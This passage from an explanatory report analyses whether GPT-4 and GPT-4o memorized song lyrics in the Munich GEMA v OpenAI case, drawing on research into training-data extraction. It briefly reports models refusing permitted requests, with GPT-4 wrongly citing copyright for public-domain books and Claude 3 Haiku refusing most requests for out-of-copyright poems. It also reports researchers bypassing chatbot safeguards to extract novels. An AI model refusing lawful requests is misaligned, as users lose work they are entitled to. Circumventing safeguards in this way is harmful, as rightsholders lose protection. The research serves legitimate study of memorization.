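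At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 GB. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size whose training text took up around 7 TB, nearly 2,000 times as much. Even with good compression, the model could not store all of that text word for word. This supports OpenAI's description of a model as mainly a record of general patterns. But a lyric of 1,500 characters takes up only about 12,000 bits uncompressed, the capacity of about 3,300 parameters. A model with billions of parameters therefore has room for thousands of lyrics, far more than the nine songs.

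Morris and colleagues then trained models on real web text after carefully removing duplicates. The models memorized individual samples until they reached capacity, then memorized less and learned more reusable patterns. With enough data, they completed training sequences no more often than sequences they had never seen. This suggests that little of an average text can be extracted if it appears only once in a very large dataset. The result applies less to a hit song, because its lyrics appear on many websites and the researchers had removed such duplicates.

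### What this means for lyrics

OpenAI told the Munich court that all nine lyrics were freely available online and that it had collected each from a web page whose settings did not block the crawler. GEMA disputed that the rightsholders had agreed to this, but did not claim that the lyrics were hard to find. Well-known songs tend to appear on many lyrics sites, fan pages and guitar-chord sites.

A chorus is more likely to be memorized than a verse because it also repeats within the song. Suppose 50 web pages print a song in full, with each verse once and the chorus four times. If the developer keeps all 50 pages and trains the model on each page once, the model processes each verse 50 times and the chorus 200 times.

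The advantage is probably smaller than four to one. Some pages print the chorus once and then write only "chorus". If 20 of the 50 did so, the total would fall from 200 to 140. The model can also copy later choruses on a page from the first, as with ChatGPT's repeated chorus in "Es schneit". Suppose it gives a word a probability of 30% in the first chorus and 95% in each of the other three. In the simplified example above, the corrections would be 0.70 for the first and 0.05 for each repeat, or 0.85 altogether. Four choruses would then teach the model only about 1.2 times as much as one. Separate quotations of the chorus in reviews, forum posts and articles may contribute more to memorization than repeats on the same page, because the model has no earlier copy to rely on.

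Whether 200 exposures would be enough depends on the size of the dataset. OpenAI has not published that figure for GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. If only relative frequency mattered, 200 exposures among 15 trillion tokens would equal about seven in Hubble's larger dataset. An 8-billion-parameter model would probably not recite a passage after so few. GPT-4 is presumably much larger, so it would need fewer copies, and the most popular of the nine songs may well have appeared on far more than 50 pages.

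Rhyme and metre may also help by ruling out some alternatives. Suppose a model gives the correct last word of a line a probability of 10%, and words that do not rhyme a total of 80%. If the model has learned the rhyme pattern and rules those words out, the correct word's probability rises to 50% and its loss falls from 2.30 to 0.69. That word then becomes clearly the most likely after fewer repetitions of the song. This is plausible because the passages with few copies in the study by Carlini and colleagues were mostly easy to complete, but the study did not test rhyme. Rhyme can also make an invented line sound right, so it does not always favour the original.

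The answers that GEMA collected fit this explanation only partly. "Es schneit" and "36 Grad" fit it best, since ChatGPT reproduced their choruses but invented the verses. For "Über den Wolken", it reproduced the first verse as well as the chorus, so the model must have memorized that verse without the extra repetition that a chorus gets. This does not contradict the explanation, because the model could memorize both if the song appears on enough pages.

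Repetition within the song explains "Männer" poorly. The four correct lines open the first verse, and the court did not identify any correct lines from the chorus. If repetition were decisive, ChatGPT should have reproduced the chorus first. The opening lines usually follow the title on a lyrics page, so a question containing the title may lead to them more directly. Pages that show only the start of a song would add more copies of those lines. All four lines also begin with the title word, which makes part of the passage easier to predict. Nobody has tested any of these possible explanations for "Männer". In the other three songs, the pattern may be partly due to the lawyers' requests for choruses.

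Duplicate counts for the nine songs would help, but none are public. OpenAI argued in court that it could not reasonably be expected to name every source of the lyrics. Outsiders can count copies for open models whose training data is searchable. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used an index of the training data behind two open model families, which returns the number of exact copies of a sentence in about 30 milliseconds. Such a count is a minimum, since a different apostrophe or line break can hide a copy. This would be a particular problem for lyrics, since ChatGPT's answer for "Es schneit" alone contained three spellings of one word. OpenAI told the court that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, was the main collector of its training data. Researchers could therefore estimate how many archived pages contain each song, but not how many of those pages OpenAI kept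 or how often it trained on them.

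## Why a model recalls some lines exactly and invents others

Repeated training on a song raises the probability of each correct token, but a chatbot has to get dozens of tokens right in a row to reproduce a chorus. The probabilities of those tokens multiply, so small differences in each one can determine whether a user sees the real words or a mixture of real and invented lines.

### From one token to a whole song

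The chorus of "36 Grad" has 25 words, which might come to about 35 tokens. A complete song might have 300. If every correct token had the same probability and the system sampled at temperature 1, exact copies would appear this often:

| Probability of each correct token | 35-token chorus | 300-token song |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% | Practically never |
| 99% | 70% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 74% |

If the model had a 99% chance of getting each token right, it would usually reproduce the chorus perfectly but nearly always make a mistake somewhere in the full song. So when one answer contains a perfect chorus and another contains a flawed full lyric, the chorus's shorter length may explain the difference, and the comparison does not prove that the model memorized the chorus better.

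Real probabilities differ from token to token, and a single unlikely token can make an exact copy much less likely. If 34 tokens of the chorus have a probability of 99% and the remaining one has 30%, the chance of an exact copy is 21%, compared with 70% if all 35 had 99%. Unlikely tokens are probably most common at the start of a line, where a song could continue in many ways, and in places where websites print different versions. Such differences between websites may explain ChatGPT's three spellings of "gehn" in "Es schneit". A reader would hardly notice the difference, but an exact comparison would count two of the three as errors.

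The temperature setting also has a large effect. Suppose each correct token has a probability of 90% and one other token has the remaining 10%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the correct token's probability to 98.8% and the chance of reproducing the chorus exactly from 2.5% to 65%. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers these probabilities to 75% and about 0.004%. But a low temperature favours the most probable token even if it is wrong. If the correct token has a probability of 40% and the other has 60%, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the correct token's probability to 31%.

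### What follows a wrong token

The model predicts each word from the text before it, including its own mistakes, so a word in the third line may have a probability of 99% after the real first two lines but a much lower one if the second line is wrong.

The effect of a wrong token depends on whether the model then returns to the real lyric. If the model always returned immediately, it would get three tokens wrong on average in the 300-token song at 99% accuracy per token. If it never returned after its first mistake, it would produce 94 correct tokens on average and invent the rest. The first answer would look like a near-perfect copy and the second would look mostly invented, even though the model had memorized the lyric equally well in both cases.

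ChatGPT invented verses for "Es schneit" but still returned to the real lyrics for the chorus. A heading such as "Refrain" might help a model do this, since lyrics sites often put one above the chorus. The published judgment does not show whether ChatGPT's answer contained such headings.

A model can also depart from the real text without any randomness. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues describe an example in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024). They prompted the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open family of models trained on The Pile, with the first 50 tokens of a training text and compared its continuation with the next 50. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the first 36 tokens were correct. The correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding picked a different one and the rest of the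 text diverged from the original. If it had picked the correct token, the model would have completed the passage perfectly, because every later correct token was the most likely one. Sampling produced the exact passage in 16.2% of attempts.

Greedy decoding can fail in this way because it selects the most probable token at each step, regardless of what follows. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 40% and is followed by the correct continuation 95% of the time, so the complete correct passage has a probability of 38%. A rival token has a probability of 60% but many possible continuations, the most likely of which has a probability of 5%, or 3% for the whole sequence. Greedy decoding still selects the rival, although the correct passage is far more probable.

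Once the model departs from the real lyric, it continues to produce text because it can always draw another token. Patterns from other songs make certain words likely, such as a rhyme or another image of winter. The model could stop or output a message that it cannot supply the rest, but only if it gave the tokens for doing so a high enough probability. An invented verse therefore has the same style as a real one, with nothing to mark where the real text ended.

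Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied how models produce memorized text. They continued training Pythia models from various stages of training, with chosen sequences inserted into the data. They found that internal states spread across the model trigger a memorized sequence. These states represent high-level features of the text, and the model relies heavily on its general language ability to produce the sequence. This is evidence against the idea that a separate set of weights stores quotations. If the same mechanisms produce both real and invented lines, that would help explain how an answer can switch from one to the other within a verse.

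*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) divides memorized text into three types. A model recites text that occurs very often in its training data, reconstructs text that follows a predictable template, and recollects other text that rarely appears in that data. One song could involve more than one of these. The chorus of a hit is the part most likely to be recited. The four opening lines of "Männer" might be partly reconstructed, since each begins with the title word followed by a verb, but that pattern doesn't determine what Grönemeyer's men do in each line. A model that has learned a song's pattern but not its words will probably write more lines of the same kind, which may be how some of the invented verses arose.

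A model may also invent a passage even when it has memorized the real one. *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, produced made-up text when asked for Stieg Larsson's novel *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*, although it seemed to have memorized the actual text. A different prompt might have produced the real text.

### Repeated attempts

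A passage that rarely comes out exactly may still do so if someone asks often enough. If *p* is the chance of an exact copy in one attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one exact copy is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For the 35-token chorus at 90% per token, *p* is 0.025. One hundred attempts would give about a 92% chance of at least one perfect copy, and 28 would give a better than even chance. The formula assumes the attempts are independent, so each needs a new chat.

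Hayes and colleagues based a measure of memorization on this formula, which they call probabilistic extraction. Where the usual test records only whether a single run of greedy decoding succeeds, they calculate how many attempts someone would need to have a chosen chance, *q*, of obtaining the text at least once:

n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

A researcher can calculate the chance of an exact match without making all those attempts. They run the real text through the model once, record the probability of each correct token given the real words before it, and multiply those probabilities. Hayes and colleagues checked this method on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations for each, and the results matched the formula.

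They then tested 10,000 Enron emails from The Pile. With greedy decoding, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced the next 50 tokens for 1.3% of them. With sampling and no practical limit on attempts, the figure rose to 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, it rose from 3.07% to 16.07%. Greedy decoding therefore missed most of the emails that a very persistent user could have extracted.

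The greedy rate also overstated what an occasional user would see. For the smaller model, sampling came close to that rate only after more than 17 attempts, counting emails with at least a 50% chance of appearing. With a 99.9% threshold, it took more than 169 attempts. The choice of test could also change which model had the higher rate. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had a higher greedy rate than a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, but a lower rate under probabilistic extraction.

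A large number of attempts will produce some text by coincidence, but far too little to explain the results for the training data. Hayes and colleagues tested this with 10,000 emails from a different collection, which the model had not seen in training. With 500,000 attempts, 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, use the same measure for books. They count a 50-token passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 87% per token. They consider this threshold cautious for scientific purposes, but say a court might reasonably want a higher one, since a copy that takes thousands of prompts to obtain poses a limited practical risk. They test only models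 that simply continue a text, because the method suits these better than chatbots, which may refuse or write an introduction first. If ChatGPT gave the lyrics in only half of all chats, for example, its chance of printing an exact chorus would be half the probability calculated from the chorus's tokens alone.

Exact matching is also too strict for many lyrics, as the spellings of "gehn" show. Hayes and colleagues extended their definition to include texts within a chosen distance of the original, but calculating the combined probability of all such texts takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 35-token chorus has about 1.75 million variants that differ in a single token. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) finds a minimum value for this probability with less computation. Greedy decoding keeps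 only the most probable token at each step, whereas beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts, so it can retain a correct token even when another is more probable at that step. The method constrains the search to estimate the probability of near-copies.

Near-copies can be much easier to obtain than exact ones. Cooper and colleagues report that in their more recent work they could often extract a near-exact copy of a passage in one try, with no randomness in the model's word choice, even when the chance of sampling the exact wording was only about one in 1,000.

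### GEMA's explanation of the errors

GEMA held that the models contained the complete lyrics, so it blamed the errors in ChatGPT's answers on randomness in the decoding step. It argued that greedy decoding would make the answers deterministic, like the model itself. Greedy decoding should give the same answer to the same input every time, apart from small rounding differences in the computation. But that answer could still be incomplete or, as in the Pythia example, wrong every time.

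According to LG München I, GEMA also argued that the tokens of memorized text often have probabilities close to 100%, making its reproduction practically unavoidable, and that the chatbot therefore works like a database. This is hard to reconcile with GEMA's claim that chance caused the errors in the lyrics. To reproduce a 300-token song exactly in 99% of attempts, a model would need an average probability of about 99.997% per token. With probabilities that high, sampling would rarely cause an error.

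Yet all nine answers in exhibit K 2 departed from the originals. If each had been an attempt at a complete 300-token song, with a 99.9% chance of getting each token right, the chance that all nine would contain an error would have been about one in 190,000. With a 99% chance per token, it would have been 64%. These figures are rough, because the songs differ in length and the lawyers sometimes asked for just a chorus or a verse. But they make it very unlikely that the models had memorized all nine lyrics well enough to reproduce every token with near certainty.

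ChatGPT also invented verses for "36 Grad" and "Es schneit", which is hard to explain if chance mainly affected the remarks around the lyrics, as GEMA claimed. If the model had memorized verses and choruses equally well, one would expect errors in the choruses too. The simplest explanation is that it had memorized the choruses better. However, an unlucky random word choice at the start of a verse could have had the same effect, and one chat per song is not enough to rule this out.

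### OpenAI's explanation of the errors

OpenAI denied that it uses a separate decoding step. It also argued that a model contains no probabilities, because these arise only when the model processes a prompt. This correctly describes the calculation. A lyric's probability therefore depends on the prompt, and asking about the chorus may give a different result from asking for the whole song.

But OpenAI went further and argued that the probabilities could not be determined. A developer may not know in advance which token a random draw will select, but it can calculate how likely each token is for a given model and prompt. Before GPT-4 generated any of its answer to the lawyers' question, someone with access to the model could calculate the probability of the "36 Grad" chorus.

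OpenAI described nearly all the answers as hallucinations, which fits the invented verses but not the 14 consecutive lines of "Über den Wolken" that ChatGPT reproduced word for word.

A percentage can describe a mixture of real and invented lines better than a single label, but it depends on how one counts. *Beyond English* (2025) scores the lyrics that language models produce by the share of lines that do not occur in the real song, and shows the calculation both with all lines and with each distinct line counted once. If the answer for "Es schneit" had 16 different invented lines as well as its three eight-line choruses, 40% of its lines would be false. Counting each distinct line once, and ignoring spelling changes, would raise that to 70%, because the chorus has only seven different lines.

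### How to tell the two explanations apart

Greedy decoding would be a useful first test. OpenAI's objection that it can impair a model is a reason not to use it in the product, but it would not prevent a single run for evidence. Token probabilities would reveal more, because they can also identify the cases in which greedy decoding goes wrong despite strong memorization. For a 50-token verse, the results might look like this:

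| Probability of the correct tokens | Exact copy when sampling at temperature 1 | Greedy decoding | Likely cause of errors in sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% each | 61% | Exact | Chance |
| 60% each, always the first choice | Practically never | Exact | Chance |
| 99% each, except one with 30% and a stronger rival | 18% | Wrong from that token on | Mainly one weak point in a well-memorized verse |
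| 20% each, usually behind a rival | Practically never | Wrong from early on | Incomplete memorization |

The first two results would support GEMA's explanation for that verse, and the last would support OpenAI's view that the model had made it up. The third would fall between these two explanations. The second row shows why a low probability of sampling a text exactly is not enough to show that the model lacks it.

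LG München I mentioned that, besides the token probabilities available through OpenAI's programming interface, researchers can use perplexity and entropy to detect memorized text even without the training data. Perplexity is 1 divided by the typical probability of the tokens, so it is about 1.01 if each token has a probability of 99%, and 5 if each has a probability of 20%. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability across the possible next tokens. Both tend to be low when a model reproduces memorized text, but they are also low for stock phrases that any model could predict.

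The published judgment includes neither a greedy run nor token probabilities for the nine songs, though the unpublished exhibits may. The court considered it sufficient to compare the lyrics with the answers, and left open how memorization works in detail. Its findings therefore do not settle whether the models had memorized the verses that ChatGPT got wrong.

A later measurement would have to start from the same questions that GEMA's lawyers asked. If testers instead supplied the first half of a verse and checked how accurately the model produced the second, they would remove any chance of the model making a mistake in the first half. The result might show that the model had memorized the rest of the verse, but it would overstate how easily an ordinary user could get those lines by asking for the song by name.

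## What tests on lyrics, books and commercial chatbots have found

GEMA's lawyers asked for songs by title and compared the answers with the originals. Researchers more often give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues with the original words. The amount reproduced ranges from about 1% of randomly chosen training text to nearly all of a famous novel, largely because the studies used different texts and counted matches differently.

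### The standard test

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test for memorization. A researcher takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and counts a success only if it produces the other 50 exactly. In English, 50 tokens are about 38 words. Text that a model completes this way is called discoverably memorized, while text is extractably memorized if someone without access to the training data can find a prompt that makes the model produce it. GEMA's questions are closer to a test of extractable memorization, since the lawyers supplied only a title.

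A chatbot given a passage may refuse or reply to it instead of continuing it, so its failure to reproduce the text is weak evidence that it has not memorized it.

A successful test can also mislead if the prompt contains the answer. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, asked an open model, OLMo 2, to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that it had never seen. It repeated both at the same rate because it only had to copy the prompt.

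### Measuring the overlap

Suppose the original is "The last ferry leaves at dawn and the harbour falls silent." One model changes "dawn" to "noon". Another swaps the two halves and writes "The harbour falls silent and the last ferry leaves at dawn." Ignoring capital letters, the common measures give these results for the 11 words:

| Measure | What it counts | "Noon" for "dawn" | Halves swapped |
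|---|---|---|---|
| Longest common substring | Longest unbroken run of matching words | 5 | 6 |
| Longest common subsequence | Matching words in the same order, with gaps allowed | 10 | 6 |
| Word overlap | Shared words in any order | 10 | 11 |
| Edit distance | Words to insert, delete or replace | 1 | 10 |

A related score, ROUGE-L, is the longest common subsequence as a share of the text, here 0.91 and 0.55. Most readers would call the "noon" version the closer copy, but it scores worse on two of the four measures. One wrong word in the middle of a verse cuts the longest unbroken run roughly in half.

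Some researchers therefore allow small differences. Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs and Memorization*, accepted a differing word if the two words before it matched. They found 31,747 matches of more than 160 characters this way, compared with 20,811 using exact matching. The differences mostly came from British and American spelling, changes between editions, or single words the model left out. When they allowed two differing words in a row, false matches began to appear.

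Comparing words cannot detect when a story copies another's plot in new wording. *CopyBench* (2024) also tests for this by comparing events and characters, but it uses popular fiction, not lyrics.

### How long a match has to be

Short matches often happen by chance. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues gave OLMo 2 the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.5% of the passages from its training data. It also did so about a quarter as often for passages it had not trained on, so roughly 24% of the apparent successes were not evidence of memorization.

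This is why most researchers require at least 50 tokens. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises a study which reported that modified versions of three models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. That study counted every run of five matching words and used about 100 times as much generated text as the books contained. A phrase like "two cups on the table", Cooper's example, could easily appear in that much text by coincidence. Cooper accepts the study's longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, as genuine. Of the four passages the Munich court singled out, only the one from "Über den Wolken", at about 75 words, is clearly longer than 50 tokens.

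Two early studies helped establish the practice. In 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate text and then searched the web for that text. They found more than 600 passages that GPT-2 had memorized word for word, which OpenAI helped confirm. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extended the approach and, according to Mueller and colleagues, extracted gigabytes of memorized text from widely used models. Nasr's team also obtained training text from ChatGPT despite its safeguards. OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so the team compared the output with a large collection of similar text and accepted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens.

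Length is an indirect measure of whether the model gives a text a higher probability than it would give to comparable text it had never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues measured this directly for 50-token passages from books, using the open model Llama 3.1 70B. They set the probability threshold for memorization using a similar book that was not in the training data, and it ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ depending on the book. A passage with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing would easily pass, although no user would expect to see it. They therefore propose calling a text extractable only if it passes this comparison and the model is also almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

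### Tests on song lyrics

Researchers were testing models on lyrics before ChatGPT existed. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) took songs from the American year-end charts for 2011 and 2021, gave models the first 100 words of each, and compared the next 50 words they produced with the original. The models included versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.

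Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SHIELD*, came closer to GEMA's method. They took the 100 most-streamed songs on Spotify and asked eight models for the lyrics by title and artist. In a separate test they gave the models only the first 50 words. The table shows how often each model refused, and the longest run of words that matched the real lyrics, first as an average over the songs and then, in brackets, for the song with the longest run:

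| Model | Refused when asked by title | Longest run in words | Refused after the opening | Longest run in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 1.7 (5) | 17% | 4.3 (42) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95% | 1.8 (5) | 1% | 8.2 (45) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 2.3 (8) | 74% | 1.9 (4) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 12.0 (101) | 3% | 3.6 (35) |
| Gemini Pro | 2% | 9.1 (48) | 7% | 4.6 (45) |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 8.4 (66) | 0% | 13.2 (63) |
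| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 3.8 (28) | 1% | 8.1 (51) |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 3.0 (11) | 1% | 4.2 (38) |

The averages are low even for models that hardly ever refused. Mistral 7B refused one request in 100 but never reproduced more than 11 consecutive words when asked for a song by title, so it presumably invented most of what it wrote. Results also varied widely between songs, which the averages don't show. Gemini 1.5 Pro reproduced 101 consecutive words of one song, and its highest ROUGE-L score was 0.915, which means a nearly complete copy.

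GPT-4o's results are the most relevant to the Munich case, but they differ from GEMA's evidence. The model refused all 100 requests by title, whereas GEMA's lawyers got lyrics from agents based on GPT-4o by asking equally simple questions. The lawyers had told their agents to act as lyrics experts and asked in German for German songs, and OpenAI may have changed the model or its safeguards between the two tests. Any of these could explain the difference, but neither test separates their effects.

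GPT-4o's refusals do not show that it had failed to memorize the songs. When given the opening words, it refused only 17% of the time and matched up to 42 words in a row. That figure may overstate memorization, because songs repeat themselves and a model may copy words from the prompt. Results for 100 famous English poems that are out of copyright are better evidence. Across both kinds of prompt, GPT-4o refused 1.5% of the time, and its longest matching run averaged 59 words. It could evidently recall short, well-known verse very well when it did not refuse. Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of the time even for these poems, so its low scores are weak evidence of how much it had memorized of either poems or songs.

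None of these tests covers German lyrics. *Beyond English* tested seven models, including GPT-4o, with a question almost identical to GEMA's that gave the song's title and singer, but its songs are in English, Chinese, French and Korean. GEMA's nine songs seem to be the only German ones for which anyone has published such results.

Recent evidence on lyrics is also limited. *HarmProfile* (2026), a collection of unsafe answers from leading models, includes one in which Grok 4.1 Fast gave a long excerpt from a Taylor Swift song after a plain request for its full lyrics. This shows that such answers still occurred, but a single example picked to illustrate a problem cannot show how common they were. There appears to be no published rate of such answers for the models in use at the end of 2026.

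*Bob's Confetti* (2025) found that a music model's songs resembled a well-known original much more closely when the supplied words sounded like the original than when they only shared its meaning. This fits the idea that the sound and rhythm of a lyric can help a model retrieve it. However, the samples were small and the study measured recall of the recording, so the result does not apply directly to chatbots.

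### Books under a German threshold

Mueller and colleagues are the only researchers here who built their test around German law. They chose 20 bestselling books still in copyright and 20 popular ones in the public domain, all originally written in English. They then put 1,147 prompts to each of seven chat models, mostly ordinary requests for a quotation or a chapter, and repeated the whole series 25 or 30 times. They counted only matches longer than 160 characters and calculated how many such characters each model produced per book:

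| Model | Copyrighted books | Public-domain books |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 775 | 33,034 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 697 | 1,899 |
| Vicuna (13B) | 522 | 3,447 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62 | 2,716 |
| Luminous (70B) | 6 | 218 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 4 | 159 |
| OpenGPT-X (7B) | 0.3 | 0 |

GPT-4 printed more copyrighted text than any other model, but it printed about 43 times as much from the public-domain books. Part of that gap may exist because old books have more copies online. But Llama 2, also a large model, printed less than three times as much from the public-domain books as from the copyrighted ones, so much of GPT-4's gap probably comes from training it to refuse. GPT-4 often cited copyright when it refused, sometimes wrongly. For instance, it gave a book's correct publication date but still treated the book as protected.

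OpenGPT-X and Luminous are European models trained on text balanced across five languages, including German. They had low figures for copyrighted books, but they deserve little credit for copyright compliance because they also reproduced little or nothing from the public-domain books.

The 160-character limit comes from a German law on platforms where users upload content. Under certain conditions, that law presumes that a quotation of up to 160 characters is permitted. Mueller and colleagues point out that European copyright law has no general minimum length. The Munich court found the 15 words from "Männer" protected, and a passage that short would normally fall below their limit. A long match, on the other hand, may consist of unprotected text. For this reason, *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that such tests can show memorization without showing infringement.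 Their scores are best used to decide what a lawyer should examine.

### Whole novels

Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, either whole or in part, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some books completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the first few words, it could reproduce nearly the entire novel with no randomness in its choice of tokens. Results can therefore differ completely between two books in the same training data, so a single figure for books in general would not show how much of a particular book a model has memorized.

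Ahmed and colleagues then tested four commercial models on 13 books, 11 of them in copyright, in August and September 2025. Since exact matching is too strict for a text of that length, they devised a score called near-verbatim recall. They find every exact run of matching words, join runs separated by very small differences, and discard any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words. The score is the number of matching words that remain, divided by the number of words in the book. If a model reproduces 80 words, gets one wrong, and then reproduces another 60, all 140 matching words count. A separate match of 60 words would not count, and neither would the 14 correct lines of "Über den Wolken".

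For the first Harry Potter book, their best runs gave these scores:

| Model | Share of the book reproduced |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Gemini and Grok continued the book when simply asked to, but the researchers had to bypass safeguards to get the results for Claude and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter and refused to continue, so its 4% may reflect the refusal more than the limits of what it had memorized. The settings also differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them.

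These scores are far from typical even within the study, where most experiments yielded 10% of a book or less. The researchers had also mainly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized well, so the models would surely have reproduced less of a random selection from a library. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did produce nearly all of two copyrighted books and two in the public domain, which shows that a commercial model can memorize almost an entire novel. All four models are now old. The researchers warned the companies in September 2025, and three months later their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

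### Why the rates differ so much

Most of a training set consists of text that few people have copied, and models seldom memorize such text. Suppose a collection contains one million passages, of which 2,000 come from famous songs and books, and a model can reproduce 60% of the famous passages (1,200) and 0.1% of the others (998). A researcher who samples at random would report a rate of about 0.22%, while one who tests only hits and bestsellers would report 60%.

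These numbers are invented, but real studies show a similar pattern. *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* found that models reproduced more of popular books, and that larger models reproduced more than smaller ones. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that models that have memorized nothing else of a book have often memorized its copyright notice, because the same standard wording appears in many books. Popularity matters mainly because it leads to more copies of a text.

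The overall rate also includes a lot of text that is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that a check of its multilingual model's training data flagged 51 documents as possibly memorized. Of these, 23 were translations paired with their originals, 13 were computer code and 6 were mathematics. Only a handful were ordinary prose. Code and paired translations are easier to predict, so some of those matches may not be memorization.

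### "Rare bug" or "at least 1%"

In Munich, GEMA quoted OpenAI's phrase "rare bug" against it. The phrase seems hard to reconcile with GEMA's figure of at least 1% of the training data. According to heise online's *Autocomplete*, OpenAI also used the phrase in its dispute with *The New York Times*, which had extracted whole articles from ChatGPT. OpenAI said the newspaper had used misleading prompts and that no real user would behave that way.

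GEMA's figure has some support beyond the GPT-Neo estimate described earlier. Mueller and colleagues cite technical reports on two Google model families that also suggest a share of around 1% for someone who has the training data. But none of this work covers GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the share is likely to fall as datasets grow.

A rough calculation shows why. The model with 8 billion parameters discussed earlier had about 7 TB of training text and room for about 3.6 GB of memorized information. One per cent of that text is about 70 GB. Even compressed to an eighth of its size, it would take up nearly 9 GB, more than twice the room the model has. The model could memorize 1% only if much of that text was repeated, since it needs to store repeated text just once. A larger model has more room, but OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, or how much text it trained them on.

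Whether reproduction is "rare" is harder to test, because the answer depends on what one counts. If OpenAI meant a share of all ChatGPT answers, it may well be right, since most people don't ask for an existing text, but nobody outside the company has the data to check. Ahmed and colleagues measured how much text from books they could obtain by trying, which is different from how often ordinary users receive it, although heise online regards their results as contradicting OpenAI's claim. The Munich court recorded only that answers partly identical to training data occur "at least in individual cases", which both sides accepted.

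The two descriptions can also both be true. Cooper notes that some models have memorized an enormous amount of copyrighted text, even though it is not a large share of their training data. One per cent of GPT-Neo's training data is more than 8 GB, enough for several million song lyrics of 1,500 characters each. A model could memorize the lyrics of every well-known German song and still have memorized far less than that.

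Neither number is therefore the probability that ChatGPT will print the lyrics of a particular hit when someone asks for them. An average over the whole training set is bound to understate that probability for songs that appear on hundreds of websites. An average over all conversations understates it further, because it includes people who never ask for lyrics.

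## Whether the outputs prove that the lyrics were in the model

The Munich court had to infer from the chats that GEMA's lawyers submitted whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained these nine lyrics, because general rates of memorization could not establish this. The inference was important because the court based its decision mainly on the finding that the models themselves contained the lyrics (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

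### The steps of the argument

In paragraphs 168 to 175 of the judgment, LG München I reasoned from five premises to a conclusion:

1. OpenAI trained both models on the nine lyrics.
2. Language models can memorize training data and reproduce it in their answers.
3. When GEMA's lawyers asked for the songs by title, ChatGPT printed text that was clearly recognisable as the lyrics.
4. The lawyers' questions were too simple to have provoked those answers.
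5. The lyrics are too long and complex for ChatGPT to have produced them by chance.

Conclusion: the models contained the lyrics.

OpenAI admitted training on the lyrics and did not deny that ChatGPT had given these answers. It disputed that the questions were neutral and that any answer could show what a model has stored.

The argument works by elimination. The correct words of a chorus could have come from the user's messages, the agent's standing instructions, a web page, coincidence or the model's weights. If the court could rule out the other explanations, the words must have come from the weights. A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann write, in an article that GEMA gave the court, "There is nowhere else it could be." Cooper and colleagues quote this line in their study of books and call the inference uncontroversial in machine learning. They also quote Nicholas Carlini's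 version, which applies only if the extracted text is sufficiently large and unique.

If a model prints the exact chorus of "36 Grad" when a user names the song, it has memorized the chorus, even if it does so through patterns learned from the whole dataset. OpenAI's account of such patterns therefore does not add another possible source for the lyrics. The court likewise considered it irrelevant whether one calls this storing, copying or reflecting patterns, as long as the model could reproduce the text.

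### How certain the judges had to be

Under section 286 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, judges must decide, after weighing everything in the proceedings, whether they are convinced that a factual claim is true. Since a 1970 decision, Germany's Federal Court of Justice has required a degree of certainty that is good enough for practical life and silences doubts without excluding them completely. This is stricter than the usual civil standard in England or the United States, where a claim only has to be more likely than not. But judges are generally free to decide how much weight a piece of evidence deserves, so no rule required GEMA to show a match of a certain length or repeat its test a certain number of times.

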